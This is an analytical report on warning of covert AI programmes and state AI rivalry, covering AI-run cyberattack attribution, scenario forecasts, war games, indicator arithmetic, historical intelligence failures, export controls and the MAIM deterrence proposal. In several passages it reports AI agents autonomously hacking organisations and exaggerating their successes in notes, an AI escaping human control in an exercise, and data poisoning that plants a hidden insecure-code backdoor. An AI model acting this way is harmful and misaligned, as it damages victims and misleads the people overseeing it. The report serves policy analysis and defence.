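ARTEX also provides the best evidence that investigators can identify the people behind AI-run attacks. iAfrica's *FBI Warns AI Hacking Tool ARTEX Is Powering Fast, Automated Cyberattacks Worldwide* reports that South Korean police arrested seven members of the gang, which had attacked more than 90 organisations and stolen about 8.2 million records, mostly with ARTEX. Microsoft attributed an October attack on customers of the software company ConnectWise to Storm-0940, a group it considers aligned with China. The security company CrowdStrike attributed another campaign to a Chinese espionage group it calls Vapor Panda. Both companies' attributions could be wrong, and neither has faced the scrutiny the arrests will receive in court.

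An AI-run attack still needs servers, accounts and money, and its targets aren't random. An intrusion that targets only submarine designs is a clue to who is behind it, even if no person typed the commands. Attackers also have to set up and secure their own AI systems, and they make mistakes. By early November, researchers had found more than 1,600 ARTEX control panels exposed to the internet, although IBTimes UK's *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using AI to Automate Attacks* notes that this doesn't show how many belonged to criminals.

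AI agents can create evidence that a human hacker would not. They often write down their plans and results so that they or other agents can continue the work later. Claude kept detailed notes throughout the GTG-1002 campaign, and OpenAI's agents left messages for one another. Investigators who obtain such notes may learn what the attackers wanted as well as what they did.

Amazon captured records of this type in October and November, when ARTEX agents attacked decoy systems it had set up to observe intruders. The largest campaign was stealing credentials for commercial AI models and using them to pay for further theft. The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks* reports that Amazon had moderate confidence that the activity came from several groups linked to China, whereas IBTimes UK reports moderate confidence that ARTEX was used. Amazon couldn't confirm what the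 agents claimed to have done on other people's systems. Since models exaggerate their successes, an agent's notes are better evidence of what it tried to do than of what it achieved.

Victim counts also need care. The attackers in the ConnectWise case tried to sign in to more than 2,250 customers' systems, but the security company Huntress confirmed only 162 as compromised. For the Vapor Panda campaign, iAfrica reports at least nine compromised organisations out of more than 200 targets, while The Vanguard USA reports about 140 breached targets.

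Infrastructure can connect an attack to a state as well as to a group. On 26 August 2026, the US Justice Department seized the internet domains behind a scanning platform and a relay network that Chinese hackers had allegedly used against American targets, including NASA and the Senate. Lee reports that the hackers worked for a company in Nanjing whose clients included the Ministry of State Security and the PLA. They had built the platform years before AI agents could do such work. Its scanners reported to central domains, which investigators could trace and seize. A network of AI agents that depended on central servers would have the same weakness.

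A list of clients doesn't show which of them, if any, ordered a particular attack. The group had also been active since 2018, eight years before the seizure. Evidence gathered over years can support sanctions or criminal charges, but a government that suspects an attack is the start of a war needs an answer within hours or days.

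## How analysts test scenarios and turn signs into a warning

A government that must decide within hours is more likely to decide well if it has already worked out what could happen and what evidence it would need. To prepare, analysts write detailed stories about possible futures, have officials play through an imaginary crisis, and list signs to watch for. A warning also needs an estimate of how likely the threat is, and none of these methods provides one by itself.

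### A written forecast of a theft

The best-known story about the theft of advanced AI is *AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. It follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, which builds AI to speed up AI research, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent. Chinese spies regularly steal OpenBrain's research secrets. They expect only one chance to steal a model's weights, because OpenBrain will notice and improve its security. China's leaders therefore have to choose between stealing the current model and waiting for a better one.

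In the story, they steal a model called Agent-2 in February 2027. One of OpenBrain's AI agents monitoring network traffic detects an unusual transfer, and the company tells the White House. The signs clearly point to a state operation. The president authorises retaliatory cyberattacks on DeepCent, but they do little damage. OpenBrain then closes many of its fastest internet connections, which makes its next model, a file of about 10 terabytes, much harder to steal.

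Forecasters who write a story like this have to specify details that a general warning can leave vague, such as how large the stolen file is, who notices the theft and how soon. Readers can then dispute particular assumptions. AI 2027's supplementary *Security Forecast* estimates security levels for weights and research secrets separately, drawing partly on anonymous polls of security professionals.

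One questionable assumption is that OpenBrain detects the theft almost immediately. It does so because the story's thieves act quickly and noisily, but RAND's experts said most state intrusions go undiscovered for years. A story in which nobody noticed the theft would be less dramatic but at least as useful for planning. In AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, China's theft of Agent-2 is also successful and unsubtle. But the same group published both stories, so the second does not independently support the first.

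### Why a vivid story is not a probability

A scenario can be plausible at every step and still be unlikely as a whole. If it has ten steps, and each has an 80 per cent chance of happening once the previous ones have, the chance of all ten is 0.8 to the power of 10, or about 11 per cent. Adding a detail often makes a scenario more convincing, even though it can never make it more probable.

The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman demonstrated this in 1982 with 115 people at a forecasting conference, most of them professional analysts. They asked one group how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to break off diplomatic relations in 1983, and another how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two countries would break off relations. The average estimates were 0.14 per cent for the break alone and 0.47 per cent for both events. Both events together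 cannot be more likely than the break alone, because any future with both also contains the break. The invasion gave people a reason for the break, which made it easier to imagine.

*AI 2027*'s forecasters have since explained that when they published, they considered 2027 the single most likely year for AGI, but their median dates were somewhat later. They therefore thought AGI would more likely than not arrive after 2027.

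### Rehearsing the decision

RAND's "Day After" exercises test how officials might react to an AI crisis. For two hours, 10 to 16 players act as senior members of the US National Security Council, and a facilitator plays the National Security Advisor. In the first turn, the players receive intelligence reports and public information about a crisis set 12 to 18 months in the future, and discuss what to recommend to the president. In the second turn, the crisis changes, usually for the worse.

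*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of Two Moonshots, the exercise that most closely matches the fear of a secret Chinese lead. In the scenario, American intelligence reports that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion to achieve AGI within 12 months. The players realised they had to judge whether the technical claims behind this timetable were true. Those who thought the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage favoured more aggressive action, which would require the government to bypass its usual procedures. Those more worried about the dangers of AI itself were more willing to give up some of America's advantage in exchange for an understanding with China.

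The other exercise begins with a cyberattack in which an unknown attacker has hijacked vehicles, robots and infrastructure, killing 26 people in Los Angeles. Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) ran it four times in 2025 and described it in a second *Infinite Potential* report. If China was responsible, the players considered the attack an act of war and wanted to pre-empt Chinese action elsewhere, for example in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted China in an international coalition. If an AI had escaped human control, they wanted to work with China quickly to stop the AI spreading. The players couldn't mobilise against China and cooperate closely with it at the same time, so they asked for better ways to identify an attacker. They also looked for measures that would make sense whoever was responsible, such as isolating data centres that might be compromised.

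In the second turn, the players learn that AI agents carried out the attack on their own. The OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face raised the same question in real life, on a much smaller scale, less than nine months after RAND published its report.

These exercises are good at showing what information decision-makers would want and which beliefs would change their recommendations. They can't show how likely the crisis is, because RAND's designers chose it. They also can't show whether the United States would notice a Chinese crash programme, because the players are given the intelligence at the start. The players are not a representative sample of officials. Smith and colleagues counted 17 current or former government principals or staff among the 50 participants, and one of the four groups had only one.

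The method has since spread. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports ten runs of a biological scenario with 119 participants. Shamir, van Soest and colleagues (2026) ran exercises with senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France, described in *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*. In August, CNAS (2026) recommended an exercise on when and how the United States might intervene to stop China from developing AGI, and also recommended preparing to steal the technology if China gets it first. A Chinese analyst might well read this as a sign of American intentions, but a think tank's advice is only weak evidence of what a government will do.

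### Making a list of signs

To make an indicator list, analysts ask what a state would have to do to carry out a suspected plan, and which of those actions an outsider could see. For a covert AI programme, the list might include missing chips or specialists who stop publishing. Writing the list in advance makes it harder to decide afterwards that whatever happened was suspicious. It also prompts analysts to record when a sign on the list does not appear.

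A poor list of warning signs can make a false belief look well supported. In 1981, the Soviet leadership feared a surprise nuclear attack, and the KGB began an operation called RYaN to look for signs of one. It told its officers in London to watch for lights on late at the Ministry of Defence and for an increase in the price paid for donated blood, although British donors are not paid. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who secretly worked for Britain, later said that he and his colleagues didn't believe an attack was coming but reported alarming signs because Moscow had asked for them. Moscow could then treat these reports as confirmation of its fear.

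Analysts can use an indicator list to identify what deserves investigation. To judge how worried a government should be, they also need to estimate how often each indicator would appear if nothing were wrong.

### From signs to a probability

Suppose an analyst starts by estimating a 5 per cent chance that a rival has a covert AI programme. A sign then appears that is found in 60 per cent of cases where such a programme exists and in 10 per cent of cases where none exists. These figures are illustrative, because nobody has seen enough covert AI programmes to measure the real rates.

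In 10,000 cases like this one, a programme would exist in 500, and the sign would appear in 300 of those. The sign would also appear in 950 of the 9,500 cases without a programme. Of the 1,250 cases with the sign, 300 would therefore involve a programme, or 24 per cent. Seeing the sign raises the probability of a programme from 5 to 24 per cent, but an innocent explanation is still about three times as likely.

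If a second, independent sign is equally strong, it appears in 180 of the 300 real cases and 95 of the 950 innocent ones. The probability that a case with both signs is real is then 180 out of 275, or 65 per cent.

A second sign from the same source adds no evidence. If two newspapers quote the same official, the second article would have appeared whether or not the official was right, so the probability stays at 24 per cent. Many sources are partly independent. If, once the first sign has appeared, the second appears in 80 per cent of the real cases and 40 per cent of the innocent ones, the probability rises only to 39 per cent.

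The absence of the first sign is less informative than its presence. The sign is absent in 200 of the 500 real cases and 8,550 of the innocent ones, so its absence lowers the probability that a case is real from 5 to 2.3 per cent. If the sign appeared in 95 per cent of real cases, its absence would lower the probability to 0.3 per cent.

The same calculation shows how different signs can be. All the frequencies in this table are again illustrative.

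| Sign | Appears if there is a programme | Appears if there is none | 5% becomes, if seen | 5% becomes, if not seen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The armed forces buy a civilian AI model | 90% | 90% | 5% | 5% |
| Specialists in one subject stop publishing together | 50% | 25% | 10% | 3.4% |
| A large chip shipment never reaches its declared address | 60% | 10% | 24% | 2.3% |
| A credible insider describes the programme | 5% | 0.1% | 72% | 4.8% |

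An insider's account is by far the strongest evidence in the table, but a government can infer almost nothing from not having one.

Analysts can also mislead by reporting only the signs that appear. Suppose they watch for 20 independent signs, each as strong as the missing shipment. In an innocent country, two of the 20 will appear on average. A report that mentions only those two would suggest a probability of 65 per cent. Counting the 18 that did not appear would reduce it to almost zero, unless the rival was hiding them.

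Analysts may also start from different estimates of how likely a covert programme is. After the same two signs, one who started at 1 per cent arrives at 27 per cent, and one who started at 20 per cent arrives at 90 per cent. They disagree because of their starting estimates, although they may appear to disagree about the new evidence.

### When to raise the alarm

The probability at which a government should act depends on how harmful a missed programme would be compared with a false alarm. If missing a real programme would be ten times as harmful, it makes sense to act when the probability is above one in 11, or about 9 per cent, and a single sign would be enough. This might apply to a minor response, such as photographing a site again or questioning a source. If a false alarm would be three times as harmful as a missed programme, as it might be if the response were a military attack, the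 threshold is 75 per cent, and even two independent signs would not be enough.

The warning also has to convey the probability clearly. In 1951, the CIA wrote that an attack on Yugoslavia that year was a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, one of the founders of American intelligence analysis, had meant a probability of about 65 per cent. When he asked the colleagues who had agreed on the phrase what they had meant by it, their answers ranged from 20 to 80 per cent.

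### A bomb four years early

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949, before the earliest date that American intelligence analysts had thought possible. They had estimated that the test would happen in mid-1950 at the earliest, and most probably in mid-1953.

On 3 September, an American aircraft over the North Pacific collected radioactive dust from the test. On 20 September, while scientists were studying the dust, the CIA issued a memorandum that repeated the old dates. President Truman announced the explosion three days later. The United States could detect a nuclear explosion but had not known how close the programme was to producing one.

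Analysts had based the estimate largely on how much uranium ore they thought the Soviet Union could get, and they underestimated its supplies. They also didn't know how much the Soviets had learned from Klaus Fuchs. Estimates of a covert AI programme could be wrong for similar reasons. An analyst who counts a rival's chips correctly may still put the date too late if the rival has stolen weights or better training methods.

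### Iraq, underestimated and then overestimated

Before the 1991 Gulf War, international inspectors regularly visited Iraq's declared nuclear sites and reported no violations. When the air war began, the coalition's target list included two nuclear sites, but inspectors later found more than 20.

One reason was mirror-imaging, the assumption that a rival will think and act as the analyst's own side would. Iraq was enriching uranium with large electromagnets, a method the United States had used in the Manhattan Project and then abandoned as inefficient. Western analysts paid little attention to the method because they assumed a modern programme would use something better. Iraq chose it partly because it was easier to build without foreign help. A state short of advanced chips might likewise accept slow, wasteful methods that an American laboratory would reject.

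In October 2002, American intelligence agencies made the opposite mistake. A National Intelligence Estimate, the most authoritative American intelligence assessment, said that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons. Most agencies also judged that Iraq had restarted its nuclear programme, although the State Department's intelligence bureau disagreed. After the invasion of 2003, investigators found no stockpiles and concluded that Iraq had ended the nuclear programme in 1991.

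The main errors correspond closely to mistakes in the arithmetic of warning:

- **One source counted many times.** The claim that Iraq had mobile biological laboratories rested mainly on a defector known as Curveball, whose account reached American analysts in about 100 reports. He later admitted that he had made it up.
- **A sign that also fitted an innocent explanation.** The CIA thought that aluminium tubes Iraq had tried to buy were for enriching uranium. Specialists at the US Department of Energy thought they were more suitable for rockets, and Iraq had used similar tubes for rockets before.
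- **More looking mistaken for more activity.** Analysts noticed increased movement of trucks at suspected chemical sites, but American satellites had also started photographing those sites more often.

Iraq's own secrecy contributed too. Iraq had destroyed its weapons in 1991 without keeping proper records, and Saddam Hussein wanted Iran to think that he might still have some. American analysts remembered how much they had missed before 1991 and tended to treat a lack of evidence as a sign of skilful concealment. But if finding evidence would have increased their suspicion, finding none should have reduced it. In the earlier example, the sign appears in 12.5 per cent of cases and raises the probability to 24 per cent. In the other 87.5 per cent, the probability falls to 2.3 per cent. Weighted by how often each occurs, the two probabilities average to the original 5 per cent.

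The role of political pressure is disputed. A presidential commission reported in 2005 that the agencies had been "dead wrong" in almost all their judgements about Iraq's weapons. It found no case in which political pressure had changed an analyst's conclusion, but said that the general climate had discouraged scepticism. Paul Pillar, who had coordinated American intelligence assessments of the Middle East, argued that the Bush administration decided on war first and then used intelligence selectively to justify it. He also thought that repeated questions about one suspicion drew analysts' time towards it. Qian observes that people in Washington keep asking about a secret Chinese AI advantage, which is a similar kind of demand.

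### When the rival knows the list

A rival that knows which signs analysts watch for can hide them. In 1995, American satellites photographed preparations for a nuclear test in India. The US ambassador raised the evidence with Indian officials, and India didn't go ahead. But the officials had learned what the Americans could see. Before the 1998 tests, Indian engineers worked mainly at night and put equipment back in its usual place before satellites passed over. The United States learned about the tests when India announced them.

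Mirror-imaging contributed here too. India's new governing party had campaigned on a promise to acquire nuclear weapons. An official review found that American analysts hadn't taken the promise seriously enough because they assumed Indian politicians would weigh the drawbacks as American ones might.

Concealment can make a sign almost useless. If a state's precautions reduce the chance of a sign appearing from 60 to 15 per cent, seeing it raises a scenario's estimated probability from 5 per cent to only about 7 per cent, and not seeing it lowers the estimate to 4.7 per cent. A state can also plant false signs, for example to make its forces look stronger or to send investigators to the wrong place. Analysts therefore value signs that are hard to fake or hide, such as a large power supply, but these may be weak evidence of what a site is for.

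### The Chinese ship

A false alarm in 2026 shows how AI can turn a weak inference into a report that looks reliable. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, CNN, 18 September 2026) reports that the US military prepared to intercept a Chinese ship in the Middle East that spring, during the American war with Iran. An intelligence report had said the ship was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme.

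Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* summarises CNN's account. An analyst at Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's cargo manifest, which had come from the command's Pacific branch in Hawaii. The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the findings into a standard intelligence report and circulated it.

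Armed personnel were preparing to board the ship, and military aircraft were already in the air, when officials examined the report more closely. They found that the chatbot had misidentified the cargo, and they called off the operation. One source told CNN that the report was "entirely false" and "almost started a war".

The story rests on unnamed sources. BOL News' *AI-generated false report puts Chinese ship in U.S. crosshairs* attributes the plan to intercept the ship to four of them, but the boarding party and the airborne aircraft to only two. The Pentagon and the Pacific special operations command didn't respond to CNN. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) reports that US Central Command, which is responsible for American forces in the Middle East, didn't immediately respond to the news agency AFP. CNN couldn't establish what the ship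 was carrying or whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government one. Engadget's *AI almost led the US military to start a war with China* goes further than the evidence when it says that the United States "nearly attacked" the ship, because the sources describe preparations to board it.

If the account is accurate, the commanders may have thought their evidence was stronger than it was. The claim about nuclear components came from the chatbot's interpretation of a manifest, public information and intercepts, although these sound like three sources supporting one another. The report's usual format may have hidden the chatbot's role, because officials associate that format with work that trained analysts have checked.

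People can make the same kind of mistake without AI. In 1993, the United States accused the Chinese ship *Yinhe* of carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran, and the US Navy followed it for weeks. An inspection in Saudi Arabia, with American experts present, found none. The error caused lasting resentment in China. One of CNN's sources said that AI "allows you to get to a bad idea faster." The 2026 mistake may have happened because AI let one analyst produce a polished report quickly, before anyone else had tested the conclusion.

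One source told CNN that the episode was not isolated, and several veteran intelligence officials said that AI was increasing the pressure on analysts to publish quickly. According to Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China with false intel*, different parts of the US government use different AI tools under different rules, with no single standard for checking their output.

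### Can AI improve strategic warning?

The case for using AI is that human analysts can't read everything. In *Applying AI to Strategic Warning* (2025), a paper for the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank, and Britain's Alan Turing Institute, Balakrishnan, Knack and Clancy see two particularly promising uses. AI could track signs of conflict more accurately by using more data, and it could quickly set out what might happen after a sudden shock. This would be especially helpful for countries that intelligence services usually neglect.

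They also found that no AI system at the time could reliably predict geopolitical crises. Models have improved much since April 2025, but the two main obstacles they identified don't depend only on model quality. Crises are rare and the records of them are inconsistent, so there is little to learn from. A crisis may also depend on one leader's decision, and that leader's intentions can be impossible to work out even with good secret intelligence.

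Their report mentions two apparent successes. An American military system called Raven Sentry predicted Taliban attacks in Afghanistan, and the company Rhombus Power reportedly predicted Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Taliban attacks were frequent, so Raven Sentry had many examples to learn from, but there is no comparable record of covert AI programmes. A single correct forecast like Rhombus Power's is weak evidence that a method works unless the company also reveals how often similar forecasts were wrong.

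Searching more data will also produce more false alarms, as it does when AI companies look for distillers among their customers. Suppose that software checks 100,000 cargoes a year, finds the only two that contain parts for illegal weapons, and wrongly flags one in every 1,000 of the rest. It would raise about 102 alarms, of which only two would be real. That is still a useful shortlist, but a single alarm is not enough reason to board a ship.

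AI can also make evidence less reliable. Thomas Mulligan, a former CIA officer now at RAND, argues in *Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026) that AI helps dishonest informants invent plausible reports and support them with convincing documents and photographs. A fabricator like Curveball could therefore be harder to expose in future. Mulligan expects human sources to become more valuable for this reason, if intelligence officers test their reliability over time. He also wants all these officers to have basic AI training, because an officer who does not know a technical term may miss an important remark about a foreign project.

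Agreement between AI systems can also be misleading. A former senior US official told CNN that the government's internal tools are "mostly just copies of the commercial stuff wearing lipstick". If three agencies get the same answer from tools built on the same model, the three answers may count as only one piece of evidence.

As part of its search for signs of war, the KGB used a computer model with about 40,000 weighted factors to compare Soviet and American power. According to a US intelligence review declassified in 2015, the model put Soviet power at 45 per cent of American power in 1984, close to the 40 per cent that its designers considered dangerously low. The figure depended on the weights the KGB had chosen and on reports from officers who knew what Moscow expected, so it was less precise than it looked.

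Balakrishnan and colleagues recommend that analysts compare the results of several models and treat those results as data to analyse, not as finished intelligence. The analyst in CNN's account appears to have done the opposite. The recommended approach would have required someone to check the manifest and the intercepts before the analyst sent the report.

It will be hard to tell whether such systems give good warnings about secret AI projects. Asking a current model about the Soviet bomb or Iraq is a poor test, because its training data probably includes the outcome of both cases. A fair test would be to record its predictions in advance and check whether events it gives a 65 per cent chance happen about 65 per cent of the time. That would require dozens of cases, and governments may never learn the truth about some of them.

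## What a state can do alone: security, export controls, intelligence and threats of sabotage

A government that can't count on a warning can still make a rival's sudden advantage less likely. Without the rival's consent, it can help its own laboratories protect their secrets, restrict chip sales, spy on foreign projects and threaten to sabotage them. These measures can conflict, because a laboratory that is hard to steal from is also hard for rivals to monitor, and a threat to sabotage a project works only if the state making it can monitor that project.

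### State help for laboratories

Governments have intelligence about foreign spies that a company can't buy the way it buys security software. Suppose an intelligence agency intercepts a message showing that hackers are targeting a laboratory's supplier. The message is secret, so the laboratory needs staff with security clearances and a secure room to read it in. The agency also has to accept some risk that the hackers will notice the laboratory's reaction and work out how the agency found them.

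Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, consulted more than 20 industry leaders, officials and experts, who ranked possible measures by importance and cost-effectiveness. They ranked a national deterrence strategy first for importance, meaning clear government policies to discourage other states from stealing or sabotaging AI. Sharing information about threats and incidents ranked second for importance and sixth for cost-effectiveness. The top ten for importance also included joint public and private investment, security audits and tamper-resistant hardware for model weights. Some of the authors work for Irregular, which sells security testing to AI laboratories, and the paper discloses that Irregular could profit from several of the recommendations.

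The measure at the top of the list, deterring thieves by threatening to punish them, may be hard to carry out. The threat works only if thieves expect to be caught, and RAND's experts said that the most serious state operations rarely become public. Secure hardware, by contrast, doesn't depend on identifying the thief.

A foreign state could also tamper with a model rather than copy it. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, imagine a coding model that writes insecure software only when it detects signs that the code is American, such as naming styles peculiar to federal contractors. They cite an experiment in which 250 malicious documents in the training data were enough to plant a hidden behaviour in models with 600 million to 13 billion weights. They want teams from US intelligence agencies to test laboratories' defences, and they want a government centre where laboratories and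 security agencies could exchange warnings. They also propose voluntary technical standards and government research on detecting tampering.

Strong security slows research. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect protecting research secrets to slow research more than protecting weights does, because protecting ideas restricts more of the staff's daily work. A laboratory might therefore choose a high security level for its weights and a lower one for its methods.

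Security measures that slow a laboratory's research are worth accepting if they save more of its lead, on average, than the slowdown loses. Suppose a laboratory is ten months ahead of a foreign rival and has a 20 per cent chance each year of losing that lead to theft, an average loss of two months a year. New security measures slow its research by 10 per cent, so it loses 1.2 months of progress a year. The measures are worthwhile if they reduce the chance of theft to 5 per cent, which saves an average of 1.5 months a year, but not if they reduce it only to 10 per cent, which saves one month.

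Another drawback of secrecy, which this calculation leaves out, is that fewer people in a laboratory divided into compartments would be able to notice a dangerous or improper project. Google's employees could object to Project Maven because they found out about it.

### Vetting by nationality

Background checks usually cover a person's finances, foreign contacts and past conduct. Excluding people by nationality instead, as a government might be tempted to do after the Ding and Alfozan cases, could deprive American laboratories of many of their best researchers. The think tank MacroPolo found that 38 per cent of leading AI researchers at American institutions in 2022 had taken their first degrees in China and 37 per cent in the United States.

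Researchers who feel unwelcome may also take their skills to a rival. Qian Xuesen, a Chinese-born rocket scientist, helped found the Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California. In 1950, the US government revoked his security clearance because it suspected him of being a communist. He left for China in 1955 and later led its missile programme.

After several years of the China Initiative, a Justice Department campaign against Chinese economic espionage, Yu Xie and colleagues surveyed about 1,300 scientists of Chinese descent at American universities. About 61 per cent had thought about leaving the country. Many of them probably stayed, but an employer would also lose people who never applied.

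Nationality is a poor guide to who will steal secrets. If one in 1,000 foreign researchers would pass secrets to their home government, a ban would exclude 999 honest people for every spy. It could also miss the most damaging spies. Klaus Fuchs, who passed atomic secrets to the Soviet Union, was a British citizen by the time he worked at Los Alamos. Checks on individuals are slower, but they can use evidence such as undisclosed foreign payments.

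### Chip controls and stolen models

Export controls can limit the damage when security fails, because a thief still needs chips to run the stolen model. A thief with a tenth of the victim's chips can run about a tenth as many copies. Delaney's *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence* suggests that a shortage of compute might keep China from competing even if it had the same models as the United States.

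How much chip controls would limit a state with a stolen model depends on the task. Automating a whole field of research could take huge numbers of copies running for months, while a hacking operation might need only a few. In the British tests, a typical successful attack on the Zero Energy network cost $168. Chip controls would therefore do little to stop a state from using a stolen model against a small number of important targets.

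American policy on selling advanced AI chips to China has changed repeatedly. In January 2026, the Commerce Department began reviewing licence applications for chips such as Nvidia's H200 case by case, instead of presuming that it would refuse them. The rule that took effect on 19 November tightened controls on Chinese companies' use of American chips in data centres abroad.

The department has also applied export controls to models. In June 2026, it told Anthropic to obtain licences before providing its two most advanced models to any foreign person, including foreigners living in the United States. Anthropic couldn't quickly tell foreign users from American ones, so it disabled both models for everyone. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that businesses and governments in allied countries lost access without warning. They argue that these countries should now treat their dependence on foreign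 models as a security risk. Export controls meant to keep AI from rivals can encourage allies to look for other suppliers, including Chinese ones.

CNAS (2025) weighs protecting the American lead against promoting American technology abroad, and recommends doing both by guarding the most advanced capabilities while selling infrastructure and applications widely. This requires the government to decide which products are too dangerous to sell and to revise the list as older capabilities become common.

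### Do controls slow rivals or spur them?

DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not a lack of money. This is good evidence that the controls hurt, because he had little reason to flatter American policy. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, called the controls a failure in May 2025 and said they had energised Chinese competitors. Nvidia loses sales because of the controls, but his argument doesn't depend on his motives, because a Chinese chip maker is more likely to find customers if they can't buy from Nvidia.

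Both men could be right. Export controls can leave a rival short of chips for several years while helping it build an industry that will no longer need foreign chips. The value of the controls then depends on when advanced AI arrives. A government that expects the decisive period to come soon will care more about the immediate shortage than one that expects a contest lasting decades.

People often cite DeepSeek's R1 model as evidence that chip scarcity made Chinese developers more inventive. R1 cost considerably less to develop than leading American models, which its developers credited partly to better algorithms. But efficient methods also help developers with plenty of chips, and American companies can adopt the ones DeepSeek publishes. It is also hard to say how much of China's push for self-sufficiency the controls caused, since Beijing adopted its "Made in China 2025" plan to reduce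 dependence on foreign technology in 2015, seven years before the restrictions on AI chips.

Export controls also make it harder to gather intelligence. When Chinese buyers switch from legally imported American chips to domestic or smuggled ones, American suppliers and customs officers see fewer of their purchases.

### Who watches foreign AI projects

The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for US intelligence agencies to work with the Department of Energy, the National Security Council, the White House science office and the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) to collect and distribute information on foreign frontier AI projects. Sharing the task combines secret information with technical knowledge, but it leaves no single body clearly responsible for a missed warning.

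In Britain, AISI tests models, and the NCSC is part of GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency. China's Ministry of State Security handles both foreign espionage and catching foreign spies.

CAISI and AISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 together in July 2026. Woodward and Rogoyski report that the model did not gain full control in any of 41 attempts to exploit flaws in browser software, whereas the most capable closed models succeeded in about 20. Such tests give intelligence agencies a baseline for China's published models, but can't reveal what a company has kept for itself or for the state.

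*Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), a commentary by Jason Ross Arnold in AI Frontiers, argues that intelligence agencies should track algorithms, model designs, ways of learning from less data, the movement of talent and the supply of energy, as well as chips and data centres. Arnold's main example is R1, which surprised senior officials in both the Biden and Trump administrations. The Cipher Brief took their surprise to mean that the agencies had not given adequate warning.

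DeepSeek had released a preview of R1 in November 2024, two months before the full model, and it published its methods. Officials were therefore probably surprised in part because they had not read or believed public evidence. Collecting more secret intelligence would not have solved that problem, but specialists who understood the papers might have.

Arnold thinks gathering intelligence is easier for China than for the United States, because security at American laboratories is lax and Chinese companies have to assist their government. American agencies benefit from the many Chinese models with open weights, but would find it harder to get an informant inside a Chinese laboratory. Spying can also worsen the rivalry, because an intruder who copies a file to measure a rival's progress may also be stealing the method, and the victim can't tell which was the purpose.

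### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

*Superintelligence Strategy*, a March 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, proposes a way for states to act on what they learn about rivals. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang then headed the data company Scale AI. The paper argues that no major power would let a rival become the sole owner of superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses humans in nearly every domain, because the owner might use it to dominate everyone else or might lose control of it. Other states would sabotage the project before it succeeded. If every government expected this, none would have much reason to race for dominance.

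They called this condition Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* describes it as probably the most widely discussed account of the danger and how to address it. The name alludes to mutual assured destruction, in which each nuclear power can devastate the other even after being attacked, but MAIM relies on stopping a project early rather than retaliating afterwards. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) compares it to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme.

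The possible actions form an escalation ladder:

1. Espionage, to find out what the rival is doing.
2. Covert sabotage, for example to spoil a training run.
3. Open cyberattacks on data centres or their power supply.
4. Physical attacks on the same targets, such as missile strikes.
5. Wider hostilities against targets unrelated to AI.

Starting with the mildest measures gives the rival a chance to back down. The proposal also includes talks about which projects are unacceptable, inspections, and data centres built far from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people.

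MAIM can work only if rivals see the project, recognise that it is dangerous, are able to stop it, and convince its owner that they would.

### Seeing a project and judging its danger

Hendrycks and Khoja think rivals can see the leading projects, because the data centres are huge and hot and most laboratories have weak security. Public estimates of data-centre power support this for the largest buildings. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, had already argued that developers could spread training over several sites or put it underground. A rival that can see a project may still be unable to tell how capable or threatening the AI is.

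A nuclear attack is unmistakable, but AI usually improves in small steps. Hendrycks has proposed one red line, a fleet of thousands of AIs that carry out AI research without human help. The fear is that each generation would quickly design a better one. *Refining MAIM* (2025), by David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, objects that laboratories are automating their research gradually, so there would be no clear day on which they crossed the line. A model's abilities can also improve considerably after training, and even its developers, who have more information than a foreign spy would, can't predict them reliably.

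Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a vague threat can still deter. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could lead to a nuclear response. They haven't defined "sufficiently", yet nobody has tested the threat by taking down the US power grid. States could clarify their limits through talks or, if necessary, through minor sabotage.

Vagueness in a threat helps when the forbidden act is easy to recognise once it happens, as a national blackout would be, but helps less when the two sides can't agree whether the act has happened. A government that continued with what it regarded as ordinary research might not understand why a rival had attacked it.

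The two sides also disagree about timing. Abecassis thinks fully automated research could reach a decisive result before rivals identified it and responded. Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections allow months to years. Even months could be short for a government that has to confirm what it has seen and prepare an attack.

### Stopping it

Sabotage may only delay a project. Developers save copies of a model as they train it, so they can return to an earlier version if someone corrupts the current one. Abecassis notes that Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11 per cent of the centrifuges it could have reached. In the crisis exercises he had seen, American and Chinese players often sabotaged each other's AI projects, which slowed both sides but never stopped either.

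Hendrycks and Khoja think powerful states could block the supply chain for the best AI hardware for months or years. Such a delay would matter if the leader were only months ahead, but less so if both sides lost the same amount of time.

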